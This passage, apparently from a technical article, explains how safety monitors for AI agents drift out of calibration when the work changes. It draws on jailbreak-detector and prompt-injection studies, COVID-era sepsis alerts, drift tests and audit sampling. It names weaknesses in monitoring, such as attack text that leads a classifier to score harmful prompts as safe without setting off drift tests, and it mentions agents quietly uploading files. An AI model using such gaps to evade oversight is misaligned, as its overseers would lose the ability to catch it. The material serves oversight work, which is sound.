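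Sol may have set off more alarms because it followed instructions better. In the quotation and template tasks, it reproduced the complete source in 93 of 96 replies, while Luna did so in only 30. DonkeyRail gives exact copies its highest scores. If that is the reason, switching to a more capable model could raise a team's false alarms even if users ask for the same things.

These percentages don't predict what would happen with real email. Half the test replies involved quoting or reusing text at length, which is surely more than in most inboxes, and Xiao wrote the source emails by hand. DonkeyRail was also a poor detector at the calibrated threshold, catching only 1 of the 19 Luna replies that passed on a working instruction, compared with 11 at its default threshold.

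### Hospital sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Unlike these experiments, hospitals had reviewers who could become overwhelmed. Many US hospitals use software from Epic, a medical records company, to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the probability of developing sepsis within six hours. At the University of Michigan, a score of 6 triggered an alert.

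Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that this threshold would produce before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They allowed at most one alert per patient per day. These are some of their weekly figures, for all 24 hospitals together:

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
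|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of hospital patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still slightly down, although the share of patients with an alert had started to rise. Anyone watching only the number of alerts would have noticed the change late, because the number of patients was falling at the same time.

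The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which sent away many patients who were unlikely to set off an alert. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set one off, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would make a share of 14%, well short of 21%. Sending patients home also can't add alerts, so the 410 extra alerts a day must have come from patients who scored higher than the patients in hospital before.

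The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study and headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, explained the decision in University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Nurses had reported a rise in alerts that felt "untenable", he said, and even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many. Pausing the alerts solves that problem but also stops them for patients who do have sepsis.

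Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021) call the extra alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. That is plausible, because a virus was suddenly causing many fevers. But Wong and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the alerts, and they think the cancelled surgery and how ill the remaining patients were could explain the higher share of patients with alerts.

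Some of the extra alerts were probably for patients who had viral sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) covered five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Among hospital stays with a positive coronavirus test, 28.2% involved sepsis associated with the virus, while 7.1% of all stays involved presumed bacterial sepsis. An alert for viral sepsis is correct if the hospital wants to know about any sepsis, but it may be of little use to staff whose procedures assume a bacterial infection. A team that reviews AI agents has the same problem if new work brings a kind of misbehaviour that the team didn't anticipate when it defined a bad case. It has to settle the definition before it can count false positives.

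So the number of alerts can't separate a rise in real sepsis from a rise in false alarms, and both may have happened.

### What later research found about the sepsis model

The model performed poorly even before the pandemic, as Michigan researchers found when they checked it against hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh puts its precision at 12%, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. It also missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Epic replied that the researchers' threshold wasn't properly tuned, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic began work on a new model in February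 2021 and later released it, with its definition of sepsis changed to match the international consensus.

The original model also performs differently across hospitals at the same point in time. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A threshold borrowed from another hospital can therefore be wrong from the first day.

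University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a later study of 77,000 adults at the university's own hospitals, suggests another way scores can change. The model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had been tested or treated for sepsis, when doctors already suspected it. Its scores may have reflected the doctors' suspicions. If so, the scores could rise just because doctors started ordering tests more readily, as they might in a pandemic.

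Better evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated comes from a study in which the patients with sepsis were known. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019, with the threshold set at a 10% risk of sepsis. Nothing as dramatic as a pandemic separated the two periods. Out of every 100 patients, the model wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 without sepsis than it would have in the earlier period, and it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis.

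### What changed in each case

In all four cases, the threshold stayed the same while the work changed. The three AI studies measured false-positive rates directly, because the researchers knew, or at least had labels for, which cases were harmless. Label shift doesn't change the false-positive rate, so it can't explain their results by itself. A team in the same position would not fix its threshold by correcting only for a new base rate. The hospital figures are not enough to draw the same conclusion.

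| Case | Shares of task types | Scores of harmless cases within a type | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak detectors | May have changed | May have changed | Not the cause |
| AgentDojo | May have changed | May have changed | At most a small part |
| DonkeyRail | Stayed the same | Changed | Not the cause |
| Sepsis alerts | Changed | Unknown | Probably rose |

False alarms usually increased on new traffic, but not always. HiddenDetect raised fewer than intended on Mistral. The reported cases may also overrepresent increases, because researchers who want to show that thresholds fail have more reason to look for monitors that raise too many alarms than for ones that raise too few.

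The largest overshoot in the AI studies was DonkeyRail's on Sol's replies. Its threshold allowed at most 3 false alarms in 192 calibration replies, but it raised 69 in 192 test replies, 23 times as many. Among the jailbreak detectors, the largest overshoot was GradSafe's on Mistral, at about six times the target. The sixfold rise assumed for server administration is well within the range that researchers have measured, although their targets were looser than the coding monitor's 1%. A much smaller rise would still exceed the review team's capacity. With 6,000 coding tasks and 4,000 administration tasks a day, the team's 110 reviews cover all the alarms only if the false-positive rate on administration stays below about 1.13%, an overshoot of 13%. On ToxicChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model overshot by at least 36%.

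## Detecting a change in traffic before any case has been reviewed

Reviewers may need weeks to label enough cases to measure a new false-positive rate, but logs and suspicion scores are available the same day. A team can compare them with records from a reference period, when the threshold worked. A clear difference suggests that the traffic has changed, which machine learning researchers call drift. Below, a "drift alarm" is a warning about the traffic as a whole, not about a single case.

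### Task types, tools and alarm rates

The easiest signal to collect is a count of tasks by declared type. If the coding system has never had an administration task, the team can notice the first one without statistics. But declared types can be wrong, for example when someone starts an administration job in a session labelled as coding, so tool logs are a useful check. Suppose 1% of coding tasks use stored credentials, which is about 100 a day. If 60 administration tasks that all use them replace 60 coding tasks, the count rises to about 160. Chance moves the count by about 10 a day, so the change is obvious on the first day. The same 60 tasks add about 3 alarms, far too few to stand out.

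*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index of how stable a group of agents is. Part of the index compares how often agents call each tool in successive periods, using the chi-squared statistic, which sums (observed − expected)² / expected over all the tools. The index also covers the order of tool calls and the values agents pass to the tools, which could help to separate deleting a temporary file from deleting a database. The usual chi-squared test assumes independent observations, but one task may call the same tool fifty times, so counting the tasks that used each tool is safer than counting the calls.

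These counts won't help if the task types and tools stay the same and only the wording changes, as in Xiao's email experiment, but the alarm rate of each task type might. At the old threshold, the first 100 administration tasks raise about six alarms, while 100 coding tasks raise about one. If administration had the same alarm rate as coding, fewer than one in 1,000 batches of 100 tasks would raise six or more alarms. The five extra alarms would go unnoticed in the overall count.

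An alarm rate that is too low also matters. The 4,000 web-console tasks described earlier raised about 4 alarms a day, compared with 43 for the same number of coding tasks, which suggested that the monitor barely responded to the new work.

### Adding up small increases

A small change may never produce a striking day. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from many ordinary-looking days. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give it in this form:

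M today = L × (M yesterday or 1, whichever is larger)

L is the probability of today's count if the change has happened, divided by its probability if it hasn't. M starts at 0. Replacing M with 1 whenever it is below 1 keeps a long quiet period from counting as evidence against a later change. The team declares a change when M reaches a limit c. If the team's model of normal traffic is right, the average time to the first false drift alarm is at least c days.

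Suppose 300 administration tasks a day replace coding tasks, which raises the average number of alarms from 107 to about 122. The team doesn't know this, but it has set up a test of 107 against 120. If daily counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), a day with x alarms gives

L = (120 / 107)^x × e^(−13)

so counts of 114 or more increase the evidence. With c = 365, the average time to a false drift alarm is at least a year. Six days might look like this:

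| Day | Alarms | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 126 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 121 | 2.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 115 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 5 | 129 | 6.0 | 125 |
| 6 | 124 | 3.4 | 423 |

M passes 365 on the sixth day. A rule that required a single day three standard deviations above average, or about 138 alarms, would not yet have triggered.

The guarantee depends heavily on the baseline. If the true average in normal traffic were 110 alarms instead of 107, L would average 1.44 on ordinary days, when it should average 1, and false drift alarms could come much more often than once a year. Weekends may need their own baseline. The test above detects only increases. To catch decreases, the team can run a second test against a lower number, say 95. Shin and colleagues prove that an average of such running totals keeps the same guarantee, so the team can average the two totals and leave the limit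 at 365.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Alarm counts use only one fact about each case, whether it scored above the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses all the scores. Let F(s) be the share of cases that score s or less. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the recent and reference values of F:

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

If 70% of reference cases score 0.1 or less, but only 50% of recent cases do, and the gap is smaller at every other score, then D is 0.2. When nothing has changed, D for two samples of n cases each exceeds about 1.36 × √(2 / n) only 5% of the time. This cutoff is 0.19 for samples of 100 and 0.019 for samples of 10,000.

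This makes the KS test a poor substitute for counting alarms. When the 4,000 administration tasks arrive, the share of tasks above the threshold rises from 1.07% to 3.05%, a gap of 0.0198. If the gap were no larger at any other score, the test would need a full day of traffic to barely detect a change that nearly triples the alarms. D can also be large when harmless scores rise from 0.02 to 0.05, even though this doesn't change the number of alarms at a much higher threshold. The test is more useful for detecting changes among low scores, as with the web-console tasks, and changes within one task type.

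### Comparing embeddings

The most expensive signal is the content of the work itself. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) checks whether cases from the same period resemble each other more than they resemble cases from the other period:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the recent batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

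If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0. If the average similarity between the batches then falls to 0.4, the result rises to 0.4. The team can find out how large a result chance alone can produce by shuffling the two batches together, splitting them at random and recalculating, perhaps 1,000 times.

Comparing two batches of 1,000 cases involves about 2 million pairs, and the team also has to compute an embedding for every case. But the comparison may detect new work that the monitor scores the same as the old work. The embeddings of the web-console records might differ from those of code edits, even though the monitor gave the records unremarkable scores.

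### How quickly these tests notice a change

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested the KS method on four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of another kind, such as known jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. The test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Leong did 800 runs, covering every combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Leong set the drift threshold by running 50 unchanged streams, recording the highest D in each and taking the 97th percentile of those values.

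A run counted as a success, or "control-validated detection", only if the drift alarm came after the change and a paired stream with no change set off no alarm. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) succeeded. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 cases. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so all 106 failures came from false alarms, either before the change or in the paired stream.

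Leong warns that the delay of 40 cases was measured on a switch from harmless reference prompts to mostly harmful new ones. The benchmark measures detection of this constructed change in scores and doesn't show whether the classifiers became less accurate. New work for a coding system would be nearly all harmless, and its scores would probably differ much less from the old ones, so the change could take longer to detect.

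The new prompts also replaced the old ones all at once. In a separate simulation, Leong mixed shifted scores into the stream at a constant rate of 12%. The KS test detected 55% of these changes, after 1,421 cases on average, while a CUSUM test on the scores detected all of them after 88. This supports using CUSUM when a new task type starts as a small share of traffic. However, the shifted scores came from a formula instead of real prompts, and each test began exactly when the change did.

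MMD on embeddings detected the change in all 120 streams that Leong tried, each time in the first full window of 100 cases. That window contained only new prompts, so the detection speed isn't comparable with the KS result.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic was a bigger problem. Leong set a KS threshold on one collection of harmless prompts and applied it to a mixture from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The rate of false drift alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% when the threshold was reset on the mixture. Like the monitors it was meant to check, the drift detector had a threshold that fitted only the traffic it was set on. Leong tested only one classifier this way and had removed harmless prompts that scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. With those prompts included, the false alarm rate might have been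 higher. For CUSUM, one run on mixed traffic gave false alarms nearly 100% of the time and another only 6.6%. Leong didn't resolve the conflict, so a team should test CUSUM on its own harmless traffic before relying on it.

### Why repeated tests raise false drift alarms

If test results are independent, a team that runs a drift test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. With ten task types, each with its own test, the chance is 40% on any single day. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests would then have a 0.5% false-alarm rate, which makes small changes harder to detect.

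Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, measured false drift alarms over 30 simulated days. The data were census records about people's income, and each day brought a fresh random batch. Besides KS and MMD, Singh tested three other detectors:

- The population stability index (PSI) sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin.
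- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones.
- Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates the difference between the two distributions directly.

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which people's recorded ages gradually rose by 20 years.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Days with a real change detected |
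|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |

The population stability index (PSI) raised a false drift alarm every day with batches of 50. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces a PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50, so at least one of the 14 columns in the data will almost always exceed the standard limit of 0.2. For a batch of 200, it is 0.045. A team that wants to test a rare task type separately may therefore have to wait several days for a large enough batch.

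MMD never detected the change in age, although it detected every change in Leong's embeddings. Its default settings evidently didn't suit a change in one column out of 14, so a negative MMD result is weak evidence that traffic hasn't changed until the team has tried the test on a known change.

The detailed results don't support Singh's conclusion that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms. KS, LSDD and MMD each have the same number of false alarms with and without the correction at every batch size. The correction makes each test stricter in principle, but this experiment doesn't show how much a team would gain from using it.

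One change can also set off a detector many times. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first drift alarm within a set period after a change as a detection and later ones in that period as repeats. Only drift alarms outside these periods count as false. A team could log its own drift alarms the same way, so that a week of repeated alarms from one change doesn't make a good detector look unreliable.

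### Tests that a team can check at any time

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains a different way to limit false alarms, based on betting. For each new case, p is the share of reference scores at least as high as that case's score. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that p will tend to be low. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so a p of 0.1 turns $1 into $1.40 and a p of 0.9 turns it into $0.60. If traffic is unchanged, the bet is fair and the money stays the same on average. A process with this property is called a martingale.

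By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever multiplying the starting money by c is at most 1 / c. If the team declares a change when $1 has become $20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false drift alarm, even if it checks after every case for years. CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee, since it only limits how often false drift alarms come on average. However, Shin and colleagues note that a change detector with a lifetime limit on false alarms typically takes longer to react the later the change comes.

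In practice, the guarantee depends on the quality of the reference data. Leong's betting-style test raised false drift alarms in at most 1% of unchanged streams, compared with 2% to 9.5% for KS, but Leong doesn't claim a lifetime guarantee because the test reuses one set of reference scores. The test also missed more changes than KS. With Leong's settings, it detected every change for the two smaller classifiers but only 57% to 77% of changes for the two larger ones.

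Betting limits only false alarms caused by chance. Prinster and colleagues point out that standard tests of this kind also respond to mild changes that do no damage, such as an increase in young patients, whose sepsis risk is easier for a model to predict. Their method adapts to mild changes and can help diagnose the cause of serious ones, but it needs true labels.

### What a drift alarm can't show

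If the KS test raises a drift alarm on the coding system's daily scores, a change in the harmless tasks is the more likely cause, because there are so many more of them. Even if all 10 bad tasks moved from the top of the score range to the bottom, D would be at most 0.001, below the 0.019 required for an alarm with a full day of traffic. But about 200 additional bad tasks could also produce a large enough D, so the alarm alone doesn't rule out an increase in bad tasks.

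For the same reason, the absence of a drift alarm is no evidence that the detection rate is as high as before. Leong ran the KS test on streams of harmful prompts with added text that made one classifier score them as safe. When applied to that classifier's scores, the test missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful only if it degrades a model's performance too far. Review teams care about this kind of change, but it is hard to recognise without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes watching how much models disagree. If two monitors usually agree about coding tasks but often disagree about administrative tasks, at least one of them is probably doing worse on the administrative tasks. The monitors could also agree and both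 be wrong.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests a drift detector for tabular models that is meant to ignore harmless changes in the data. It beat the alternatives but still raised alarms for some harmless changes, on two datasets with both models tested and on three others with one of the models. The paper describes this as the best that can realistically be expected of a method that uses no labels. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to collect labels before deciding whether to move the threshold.

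### Broken scoring that looks like drift

Scores can change even when the tasks haven't. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, its tools, its retrieval system and its refusal policy as possible sources of drift. The monitor can also fail.

When Leong tested 31 language models as monitors, 12 seemed to give every prompt, even harmless ones, the maximum score of about 1.0. The cause was the test's limit of 16 tokens per reply, although Leong first suspected the way the companies had trained the models. Many of the models were reasoning models, which used up the 16 tokens before writing a score, and the program recorded each empty reply as 1.0. In a follow-up with 100 prompts per model, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid scores with a 16-token limit, but gave valid scores for at least 99% of prompts with a 500-token limit.

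New tasks can trigger this fault without any change to the monitor's settings. For half its replies to be valid, o3 needed 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with added attack text. These prompts differed in both length and harmfulness, so either could explain the difference. So a limit that works for short code edits could be too low for long administration logs. If 2% of the 4,000 administration tasks got an empty reply, a default of 1.0 would add 80 false alarms a day. A default of 0 would be worse, because those 80 tasks could never raise an alarm.

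The team should record an empty reply as a failure and count failures by task type. It can also rescore some saved coding tasks with the current monitor. If their scores have changed, the monitor or its inputs have changed. Rescoring won't reveal a fault that affects only the new tasks, so the team needs both checks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reproduces the observed changes on old cases with known labels, treating changes in the population separately from faults in the data pipeline. In the paper's experiments with simulated faults, this separation generally gave better estimates of how the model was performing and how much a repair would help.

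### What to do while labels are gathered

If the scoring works, Leong advises investigating a drift alarm and sampling labels. Meanwhile, the coding team still gets about 305 alarms a day and has capacity for 110 reviews.

The team can start by ranking the queue. It is better to rank each task type separately, because harmless administration tasks score high and would push coding alarms down a shared list. The administration queue should be ranked by both score and how much damage the action could do. On average, only 4.9 of the 7 bad cases a day raise an alarm. If reviewers open all 64 coding alarms and spend the other 46 reviews on administration, they find about 4.3 of those 4.9, compared with 1.8 if they review alarms in order of arrival. The team can't be sure of this in advance, because it doesn't yet know how common bad cases are in administration. That uncertainty is a reason to keep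 a good share of the reviews for the new work.

The team can also hold or slow the new task type. With 6,000 coding tasks a day, the 46 remaining reviews cover the alarms from about 760 administration tasks. The system could accept that many and postpone the rest, or accept fewer if the team wants to keep some reviews for random audits. If holding every task of the new type would be too disruptive, the team can hold only the actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data.

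Opening every alarm would add 195 reviews a day, bringing the total to nearly three times current capacity. Borrowed system administrators would be especially useful because they can recognise routine commands quickly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) mentions passing flagged outputs to a stronger automatic checker instead of a human reviewer. But that checker may have no calibration cases from administration either, so for now it is safer to use it to order the queue than to dismiss alarms.

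The old threshold should stay in place for coding as long as the coding scores and alarm rate look unchanged. Raising it for all tasks would shorten the queue but discard coding alarms that are as likely to be right as before. Automatic correction is also risky. When Leong tried to adapt to new traffic by reweighting old calibration cases, the method failed without warning for three of the four classifiers.

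## Choosing cases for human review so that the labels can be used

After the coding team has opened its 64 coding alarms, it has 46 reviews a day left. It can use them on administration alarms, which is the quickest way to find more bad cases, or on randomly drawn tasks, which can show what the monitor misses. Only about 0.3% of administration alarms are bad, so opening 46 a day finds a bad case roughly once a week. Reviewing 46 random administration tasks a day would find one about every three months. Switching completely to random tasks would therefore mean finding about one fewer bad case every eight days. That is a fairly small loss in exchange for information the team can't get from alarms, as long as it draws the tasks properly.

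### What labels from alarms leave out

Credit-card companies have the same problem. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner uses. A classifier ranks each day's transactions by risk, and investigators receive alerts for only the riskiest few. They phone the cardholders and label each of these transactions genuine or fraudulent. They also check other recent transactions on the same cards, but they don't check cards with no alerts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a similar arrangement, with a small, fixed number of alerts a day.

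The remaining transactions stay unlabelled until a cardholder disputes them. If nobody disputes a transaction within a set time, perhaps a month, the company counts it as genuine. Some of these transactions are frauds that both the system and the cardholder missed. The transactions that investigators label differ systematically from the traffic as a whole, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call the resulting distortion sample selection bias.

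The coding team is worse off because, when an agent quietly uploads a file, there is no cardholder to notice a strange charge a few weeks later. If the team counts every task without an alarm as harmless, every bad case it knows about will have raised an alarm, so its measured detection rate will be 100% whatever the true rate is.

The base rate is just as uncertain, because reviewers can't separate it from the detection rate using alarms alone. With 100 bad tasks a day and a detection rate of 7%, they would find 7 bad cases, the same number as with 10 bad tasks a day and a detection rate of 70%.

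Collecting more alarms doesn't solve this. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) gives a short proof for payments that a system approves without review. The current payments whose true labels haven't arrived could all be genuine or all be frauds, and every score and label the company has so far would be the same in either case, so no calculation on those records can tell which is true. To infer anything about the missing labels, the company needs an assumption that connects them to labels it has. Random selection justifies most of that assumption, but not the part about time, which is discussed below.

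The team should also record why it reviewed each case. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) trained fraud detectors on investigators' labels and on labels that arrived later. Training a separate classifier on each kind of label and combining their outputs gave substantially more precise alerts than pooling the labels, and reacted faster to change. A team that pools alarm reviews with random audits will have trouble separating them when it needs an estimate.

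### Simple random audits

In a simple random audit, every task is equally likely to be chosen, so the share of bad cases among the audited tasks is an unbiased estimate of the base rate.

The trouble is that most audits find nothing. If the base rate is p, the probability that n random tasks include no bad case is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest base rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

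p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 / n

So if 300 audits find no bad cases, the team can say with 95% confidence that the base rate is below about 1%. To get the bound down to 0.1%, it needs 2,995 clean audits. Here is how long that takes a team with 110 reviews a day:

| Reviews spent on random audits | Audits a day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, with no alarms opened | 110 | about 27 |
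| Those left after the coding alarms | 46 | about 65 |
| One in ten | 11 | about 272 |

With 4,000 administration tasks a day, the true base rate is 0.07%, which is below the 0.1% bound, but 2,995 audits have only a 12% chance of containing no bad case. If one turns up, the team needs about 4,740 audits in total to support the same bound, and if two turn up, about 6,300. These numbers hold only if the team fixes the number of audits in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the bound less reliable.

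A bound on the whole workload isn't a bound on administration tasks alone either. Only 40% of the random audits cover administration tasks, so at 46 audits a day, the team would need more than five months to audit 2,995 of those tasks.

### Sampling by task type and score

The team can improve on this by dividing the tasks into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. If it uses all 46 audits on administration tasks, it reaches its target in 65 days instead of 163. It can also divide the administration tasks by suspicion score and sample more heavily from the higher scores, where bad cases are probably more common.

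The team then has to correct for the unequal sampling. If a task had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, it stands for ten tasks, so it gets a weight of 10. This is inverse-probability weighting:

estimated number of bad cases = sum of 1 / π over the bad cases found

where π is each case's probability of selection. The estimate is right on average because a bad case adds 1 / π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is exactly 1.

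Suppose the team does this for 30 days, with these results:

| Administration tasks | Number | Audited | Weight | Bad cases found | Estimated bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised an alarm | 7,200 | 720 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Scored just below the threshold | 12,000 | 400 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Scored low | 100,800 | 252 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120,000 | 1,372 | | 3 | 50 |

The weighted estimate is 2 × 10 + 1 × 30 = 50 bad tasks, or 0.042%. Without the weights, 3 bad cases in 1,372 audits would give an estimate of 262 bad tasks, more than five times as many. The estimated detection rate from the table is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

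The example is imaginary, so we know the true figures. At 1 in 4,000, there were 30 bad tasks, and the detection rate was 70%. The team's estimate of 50 bad tasks is too high because 30 of them come from one sampled case just below the threshold. If the auditors hadn't drawn that case, the team would have estimated 20 bad tasks and a detection rate of 100%. After a month of careful sampling, the team knows roughly how common bad cases are but very little about the detection rate.

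The audit design is weakest in the low-scoring group, where finding no bad case in 252 audits is compatible with up to 1,200 bad tasks. If the team had spread the same 1,372 audits evenly over all administration tasks and found no bad case, it could have concluded that there were at most about 260 bad tasks in total.

The benefit of sampling by score depends on what scores the nine missed bad tasks received. If they all scored just below the threshold, the weighted estimate would have a standard deviation of about 21, compared with about 51 for a simple random audit of the same size. If they all scored low, the weighted estimate's standard deviation would be about 61, while the random audit's would still be about 51. The team is auditing the new work partly because it doesn't know whether the monitor's scores mean anything there, so it shouldn't rely on them too heavily when choosing what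 to audit. A reasonable compromise is to sample the groups more evenly at first and concentrate the audits later.

The groups aren't essential. The team could give each task its own probability, for example 1 in 20 if the agent deleted data and 1 in 400 otherwise, and apply the same formula. But it needs to follow some rules:

- Every task needs some chance of selection. If the team never audits low scores, no weight can make up for it.
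- A random number has to make the choice, and the team has to log the probability at the time.
- Cases that reviewers chose themselves, because of a tip or a hunch, stay out of the estimate.

The last rule also applies to cases chosen on a good hunch. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) discusses a method in which investigators search for fraud themselves. It warns that each investigator introduces their own selection bias, and that nobody appears to have studied the effect. Such searches are still useful for finding bad cases and testing the monitor on them.

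### Audits go out of date

If the team needs 65 days to collect its audits, the oldest are two months old by the end. Random selection ensures that the audits represent the work done over that whole period, but not necessarily the work being done today.

Deng deals with this by adding an allowance for change:

bound on today's rate = bound from the audits + L × average age of the audits

where L is the most the rate could plausibly rise per day. Suppose the coding system's base rate could rise by 0.001 percentage points a day, enough to take it from 0.07% to 0.1% in a month. After 65 days of clean audits at 46 a day, the average audit is 32 days old, so the bound is 0.132% instead of 0.1%. Waiting longer reduces the uncertainty from chance but makes the audits older. The best bound the team can ever reach is about 0.114%, after 114 days. To get below 0.1%, it has to audit faster. With all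 110 reviews, it would take about 33 days.

Choosing L is the hard part. According to Deng, it can't be inferred from changes in the suspicion scores, so the organisation has to set it as a matter of policy. Deng tried to estimate L from the history of three financial datasets, but the audits were too sparse, and the typical estimates were 8 to 16 times the risk limit. Leaving the allowance out is worse, though. In simulations where the true risk was 5% above the limit, a rule with no allowance wrongly declared the risk acceptable in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with up to 61% with half the correct allowance and about 4% with the correct one.

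More auditing doesn't always mean more work in total. Deng also simulated a payment company that could approve low-risk payments automatically only if random audits showed that at most 2% of them were frauds. Analysts had to handle everything else. On one set of online payments, with labels arriving after three days, the share that needed a human was:

| Audit rate | Payments that needed a human |
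|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the company often lacked the evidence to approve payments automatically, and at 30%, audits made up most of the work. A team that holds new types of agent task until it has evidence about them could face the same trade-off, although the best rate would be different. In Deng's other two datasets, the best rate was 20% when labels arrived immediately.

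### Following a monitor's error rate as labels arrive

A fixed sample answers one question at one time. The team may also want to keep auditing and find out as soon as the monitor has become clearly worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test for this. It works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of error, and decide how much of an increase is tolerable.
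2. Use labelled cases from the reference period to calculate an upper bound on the old error rate.
3. After each new label, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since the test began.
4. Raise an alarm if the new lower bound exceeds the old upper bound plus the tolerable increase.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. As with the betting test described earlier, the team can check after every label and still limit its chance of ever raising a false alarm. Unlike that test, this one ignores changes that don't raise the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran it on a network that reads handwritten digits, distorting the images in several ways. Moving the digits sideways looked harmless but was the only distortion that consistently increased errors beyond the limit. Larger increases are also quicker to detect.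 *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related test, the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase.

On the original day, the monitor raised 100 false alarms and missed 3 of the 10 bad cases, for a total of about 103 mistakes in 10,000 tasks. If it had missed all 10, the total would have been 110. A test of the overall error rate with a tolerance of one percentage point would not detect that the monitor had stopped working. The team therefore has to track missed cases separately, with a much smaller tolerance, which again requires the sample sizes needed for the random audits.

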